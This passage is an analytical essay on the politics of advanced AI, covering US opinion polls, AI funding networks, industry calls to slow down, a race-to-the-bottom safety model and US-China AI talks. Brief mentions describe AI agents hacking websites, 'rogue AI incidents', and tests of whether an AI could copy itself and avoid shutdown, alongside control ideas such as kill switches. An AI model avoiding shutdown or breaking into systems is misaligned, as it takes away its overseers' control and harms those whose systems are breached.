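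Surveys give more evidence of what people want from AI itself. When the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Acceptance varied widely by task. Large majorities accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather and searching for financial crimes. Nearly three-quarters thought it should have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

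These answers look more like views about ends than the data-centre votes do, because greater accuracy would not obviously change them. They also vary with circumstances. In Pew's survey of 25 countries the same year, about half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Human nature cannot easily explain such a large difference between countries.

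In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that the Democratic data analyst David Shor has since described AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties favour regulation.

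Public First was arguably closer to these voters than Leading the Future was, but neither network represented people who would rather not have superintelligent AI at all. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had called in October for a ban on both superintelligent and self-improving AI. Other voters were uneasy about where technology was taking them, more than they were interested in any particular policy. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes an electorate that had grown more nervous about the future and more nostalgic for what it had lost.

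Neither network promoted the opposite vision, held by Daniel Faggella and Richard Sutton, that people should welcome machines as humanity's successors. People outside the United States had no vote, although the laws this Congress passes or blocks will affect what American companies build for everyone.

### How fast to go

The networks argued mainly about rules, but by September a more basic argument over whether AI companies should slow down had reached national politics. In July, AI company employees had published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded by calling for legislation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and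 Data Centers* (2026). The Democratic senator Chris Murphy said regulation could let the research continue without destroying us.

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". All three men publicly agreed that they were moving too fast, although they had earlier failed to trust one another with a company.

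Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, a responsible company stops when it finds a problem and doesn't need an agreement with its competitors to do so.

Meta's delay is evidence for Zuckerberg's position, but delaying one product harms a company much less than falling behind for good. Suppose a dangerous model would earn its maker $10 billion if it launched first, and a rival would launch within weeks. A company that waits alone loses most of the money and prevents little of the danger, but if both wait, neither loses its place. Amodei's second step addresses this problem, though each company would also need a way to check that the other had stopped.

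Trump rejected any slowdown. According to Axios, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", partly because he wants it to stay ahead of China. His position is about who should decide as well as how fast to go, and it allows some oversight if he controls it. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

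Since then the administration has moved a little further toward monitoring risks, but not toward slowing AI development. In October its new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin report that the force commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. It also told Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

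The politics have changed more outside the administration. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, had spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. After the election, it announced research into how to talk to voters about AI before 2028. Leading the Future also intends to keep spending, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

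### A long argument about one number

People who disagree about the pace of AI may simply disagree about how dangerous it is. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether discussion could resolve that disagreement. Its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the experiment. Philip Tetlock, who had also studied taboo trade-offs, was one of the researchers.

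Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

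The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the worried group and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The worried group's final estimate of the risk was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'.

Each side could describe the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain the disagreement. The participants also did not expect the next few years to settle it. Of the questions they found, the one whose answer would most reduce the disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by only about 5 per cent on average.

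Much of the dispute was about the more distant future. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included a wider range of bad outcomes, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Many sceptics therefore expected AI to bring serious trouble eventually, but they thought the world would change slowly enough for people to respond. They also wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen within decades. The worried group thought building minds more capable than our own was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on the sceptics.

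The study was small, and the researchers chose people who already disagreed sharply, so it cannot show how most experts would respond. It also took place before the rogue AI incidents of 2026, which might have moved some of the sceptics. But it suggests that factual disputes can be hard to settle, and that Rawls's burdens of judgment apply to forecasts as well as to religion. Nobody in either group wanted a catastrophe, yet eight weeks of argument between well-informed people did little to settle their disagreement.

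### Risk, interest, party and ends

Estimates like these can put people with the same goals on opposite sides. Suppose everyone agrees that slowing AI for several years would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, but would lose 0.5 per cent of the future's value through late cures and lost wealth. If the risk is 20 per cent, the delay removes two percentage points of it, which is well worth the loss, but if the risk is 0.12 per cent, the delay removes only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is not. The break-even point is a risk of 5 per cent, so the two sides would agree about the delay only if they agreed on whether the risk was above that level.

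People who agree about the risk can also disagree because they want different things. Someone with a fatal illness might think the same delay would lose them 3 per cent of everything that matters to them, and would then oppose it even at a risk of 20 per cent. Someone who thinks a world run by machines would be bad however well the machines behaved might support the delay even at a risk of zero. In public, all of them would probably talk about safety or progress, so their slogans are a poor guide to whether they disagree about the risk or about what they want.

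The two funding networks seem to disagree mainly about how risky AI is and how much regulation that risk justifies. They also have business reasons for their positions. Leading the Future's donors have invested in companies that state laws would burden. Anthropic could gain from rules that cost smaller competitors more than they cost Anthropic, or from a reputation for caution. These interests explain a good deal, but not why OpenAI's employees, many of whom own shares in the company, objected to a donation meant to protect its business. Some may have worried about the company's reputation, but many probably disagreed with what the money was for.

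Party explains less of the dispute so far. AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, though the Bores primary accounts for much of the Democratic total. Some Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have distanced themselves from Trump's position. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, told Riccardi that voters did not know which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, and that Democrats now have the lead. If views on AI come to signal party loyalty, many people may adopt their party's view, as the students Geoffrey Cohen studied did with welfare plans.

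The networks also have room to bargain. If Congress does nothing, states will keep passing their own laws, which Leading the Future's donors dislike, and Public First will not get the national standard it wants. A strict federal law that overrode state laws would give each side part of what it wants. The deal may still fail, because industry groups could hope to weaken the federal standard once the states had lost their power to act. Advocates of regulation would therefore want a safeguard, such as a clause restoring the states' powers if Congress weakened the standard.

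It is harder to see what bargain would satisfy voters who do not want superintelligence. Their opposition looks more like a conflict of visions, but the evidence does not yet show how many of them would object to superintelligence for its own sake. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 per cent of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The combined figure does not separate people who would change their answer given enough evidence of safety from those whose objection may be about ends rather than facts.

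## The United States, China and the race for advanced AI

American politicians who oppose slowing AI down often cite China, fearing that a country that takes precautions will lose to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this fear mathematically. In the model, rival visions lead to danger through enmity between the competitors.

### Why competitors cut corners

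In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters relative to safety level in determining which team wins.

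A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with no enmity does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, but a tenth of its victories end in disaster. Whether the cut pays depends on its enmity:

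| Enmity | Value to a team if both stay fully safe | Value to a team that cuts to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The general result follows from the same comparison. A tiny cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. If both teams are equally careful, winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* to the victories the team would have had anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

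*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With two teams and *μ* at 1, neither cuts corners on safety until enmity passes 0.5. The chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent when enmity is 0.8 and 50 per cent when it is 1. When enmity is 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both stayed fully safe. Even bitter enemies would therefore gain from agreeing to be careful, although each would be tempted to break the agreement.

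A team with no enmity toward its rival has no reason to cut safety as long as the rival is equally careful. But if it expects the rival to choose a safety level of 0.5, it does slightly better by lowering its own from 1 to about 0.8, because it then wins some of the races that the less careful rival would have won. Distrust alone can therefore be enough to start a race, as at OpenAI.

### Information, numbers and the model's limits

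Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, the danger comes from a close race. The leader's level of safety is limited to its lead divided by its enmity, because if it took more care, its rival would have reason to cut corners to overtake it. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be completely safe.

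More teams usually mean more danger. When *μ* and enmity are both 1 and teams have no information about capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

In this simplified model, every team has the same level of enmity, learns nothing during the race, and knows exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. One commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a team may need some safety precautions just to make its AI work, in which case those precautions would not slow the team down.

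Later models change some of the results. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities is often safer than letting each see only its own, because rivals who learn they are far apart race less. In a model by The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), competitors are most tempted to skip precautions when they expect someone to win soon. No record of past AI races exists to test these models against, so they are more useful for showing what could raise or lower the danger than for estimating it.

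### What the two governments say they want

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, compared the AI contest to the space race and set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It promised that AI would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It also called for allies to use American technology and directed officials to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

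China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, science, health care and government, and aims for adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In foreign policy, Beijing presents AI as something countries should share and govern together. When China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold talks, China's foreign ministry said that AI should serve human civilisation and the common welfare, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

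The American and Chinese governments' aims for AI overlap a great deal. Both want growth, stronger armed forces and machines that people control, and neither has proposed that AI should replace humanity. They differ more about political authority. China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", which in practice means it must not challenge the Communist Party. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, while China promotes new international bodies in which it would have a large say.

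Each government is also gathering partners. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, likens the American-led Pax Silica and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Pax Silica has 26 signatories and aims to secure AI supply chains, while the Chinese organization has 37 members. But the editorial also notes that Pax Silica is not binding and that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. A country that believed it had to choose between two visions of the future would probably not join both.

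Official documents are poor evidence of ultimate aims, but they show that neither the United States nor China needs an unusual vision of the future to want to develop advanced AI first.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. On this view, "race" describes American rhetoric better than Chinese policy, since American companies and officials talk of a finish line while Beijing's plans mostly concern spreading useful AI through the economy. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could cause one by persuading each side that it has no time for precautions.

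The AI Plus plan supports his view, but it is only part of China's AI effort. The founder of DeepSeek has said that his company aims at AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that its goal was superintelligence. China also spends heavily on making its own advanced chips. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that the Chinese army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. China is certainly competing in AI, but it is much less clear that its leaders believe the first country to build superintelligence will win everything.

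Trump seems to believe the race for advanced AI has a finish line. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters in November, "But whoever wins SI wins," using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence". A race can start even if only one side believes in a finish line, since the other must worry about what the first will do when it gets there.

### Fear of values and fear of power

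An American might fear a Chinese victory because the Communist Party would spread censorship and one-party rule, or because any much stronger country could dictate terms to the United States. Both fears count as enmity in the model, but guarantees and a share of the benefits could reduce the fear of a stronger country and would do less about the fear of censorship and one-party rule.

One way to separate conflict over values from rivalry over power is to look at how countries treat strong competitors who share their values. In the 1980s the United States pressed Japan, a democracy and an ally, into an agreement on computer chips and then put tariffs on Japanese electronics, so commercial rivalry was evidently enough to cause a dispute. But the United States did not treat Japan as a military threat, and it now relies on Japan and the Netherlands for the machines that make advanced chips. Shared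 values, or at least an alliance, seem to make another country's strength much easier to accept.

The quarrels between Washington and Beijing are mostly about power. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, and China answered earlier restrictions with controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Either government would have reason to do this to a strong rival even if they shared a political system. Values probably matter more to how bad each side thinks losing would be. Someone who expects a rival's victory to end free speech has much more reason to take risks than someone who expects it to reduce exports.

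Officials also frame fear of Chinese AI as a safety concern. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said in November that all AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against them, according to Frudd. His claim about the source of attacks is false. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI, an American company, has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

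### The talks of 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at their May summit in Beijing. Expectations were low. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended a modest exchange of technical advice that left out export controls, and warned that a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated those earlier talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a way to manage particular security risks. This difference need not prevent a deal, because one meeting can serve both purposes.

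Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders would use that term, but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

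If AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, the incident channel could help Beijing find out that Washington had not ordered an attack. In Fearon's terms, the channel addresses private information but not the commitment problem, since it does not stop either side from exploiting a later lead. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments left unclear which incidents would count and what each would have to tell the other.

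Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Trump said that America was at least a year ahead and would not slow down or share its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the race model, a long lead allows a team to be careful. Trump instead treats the lead as a reason not to slow down, which makes sense if he thinks the technology is not very dangerous or wants the lead for its own sake.

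On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But he said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

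Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held their talks in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China threatened countermeasures, although Trump had put off even tougher limits before the trip.

In Shenzhen the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) says the two governments define that phrase differently. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against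 its safety risks.

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first part of his description covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

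An oral promise of this kind has some value. Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither government has disowned that statement. But both armies probably want to keep their commanders in charge anyway, so the promise may restrain them very little.

The two governments announced no limit on how capable either country's AI may become, how fast companies may develop it or how much computing power they may use. Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of trillions of dollars, according to Frudd. He had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November.

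The year's diplomacy therefore supports only part of the control claim. Both governments are trying to gain an advantage in AI and have very different political systems, but they can still cooperate where a mistake would hurt them both. So far they have not agreed to anything that would require either to give up much.

### Verified limits

A stronger agreement would limit what each side may build and let the other verify compliance. In the two-team example with enmity at 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.50 if both stay fully safe. A team that cheats in secret does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. If getting caught would lower its payoff by 0.2, inspectors would need to catch cheats only a little more than a fifth of the time to deter cheating. But if winning the race would make a team too powerful to punish, inspectors would have to catch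 it before it won.

AI models cannot be counted in satellite images, but advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them and training the largest models takes thousands of them. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of each large training run, and inspectors could check records from a sample of chips against the log. This would not catch a country with a large hidden stock of chips, and it would become less reliable as developers learned to train strong models with fewer chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes a proposal for a dedicated government project to develop better methods.

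MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests a limit that would require less cooperation at first. Experts would define in advance a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. Once AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. The pause would give governments time to negotiate, but a country might refuse to stop if it feared that its rivals would use the month to catch up.

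The two sides can agree to verified limits without agreeing about ends. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while each hoped the other's system would disappear. But both sides must think the danger is serious enough to justify accepting limits, and Trump evidently does not think so yet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

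### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear could restrain the competitors without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals might begin by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this position and should make the threats clearer and build data centres away from cities.

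Sabotage would let the weaker side prevent a sudden shift in power without starting the full war that Fearon's model predicts. It also works whether a state fears its rival's values, power or carelessness. VOA reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, a state would have reason to sabotage a reckless project even if it shared the rival's vision of the future.

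The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, were among its early critics. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody knows exactly which advance in AI would give its owner a decisive lead. A rival might miss it, or attack an ordinary project by mistake. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and bombing a data centre to prevent a war with a nuclear-armed country could start one.

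This approach does not require the two sides to agree on goals, and it gives the loser no share. But each side must be able to see roughly how far the other has progressed, which is close to verification by espionage. Because they would remain enemies, each would keep looking for a way to win that the other could not see or stop.

### A joint project

Armstrong and his co-authors recommended that competing teams merge, because this leaves fewer teams and gives them less reason to care who wins. A promise to share the benefits can also make teams care less about who wins. Suppose each side in the two-team example has an enmity of 0.8, and the winner's promise would raise the value of losing from 0.2 to 0.6 while lowering the value of winning from 1 to 0.9. Enmity would then fall to about 0.33. If both sides believed the promise, neither would cut corners on safety, and the chance of disaster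 would fall from 37.5 per cent to zero. Like moral trade, this works without either side changing its view of the good.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill sketches an organisation meant to make such promises believable. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier AI outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions. The most important decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

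He also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. Half the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model, and nobody could run it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Like the Huguenots' garrisons, these safeguards would give the weaker members some protection if the promise failed.

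Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, trade in AI products, a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 per cent stake in the project. Half of that stake would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent of the whole project, although it could join and buy more.

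That is a poor offer to a country that Trump ranks second in AI. China would have to stop its most advanced work and accept a promise from a project led by its main rival. It would have no kill switch, because only founders would have one. MacAskill encourages China to join and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make joining easier, but he assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder.

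Members of the project would need some agreement about ends, because they would have to choose the AI's values together. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he expects them to allow more reflection and compromise. Outsiders would need only a share and a believable guarantee. To satisfy China, the founders would probably have to offer a much larger share and a way to stop the project if they broke their word. It is unclear whether any American government would agree to that while it believed it was winning.
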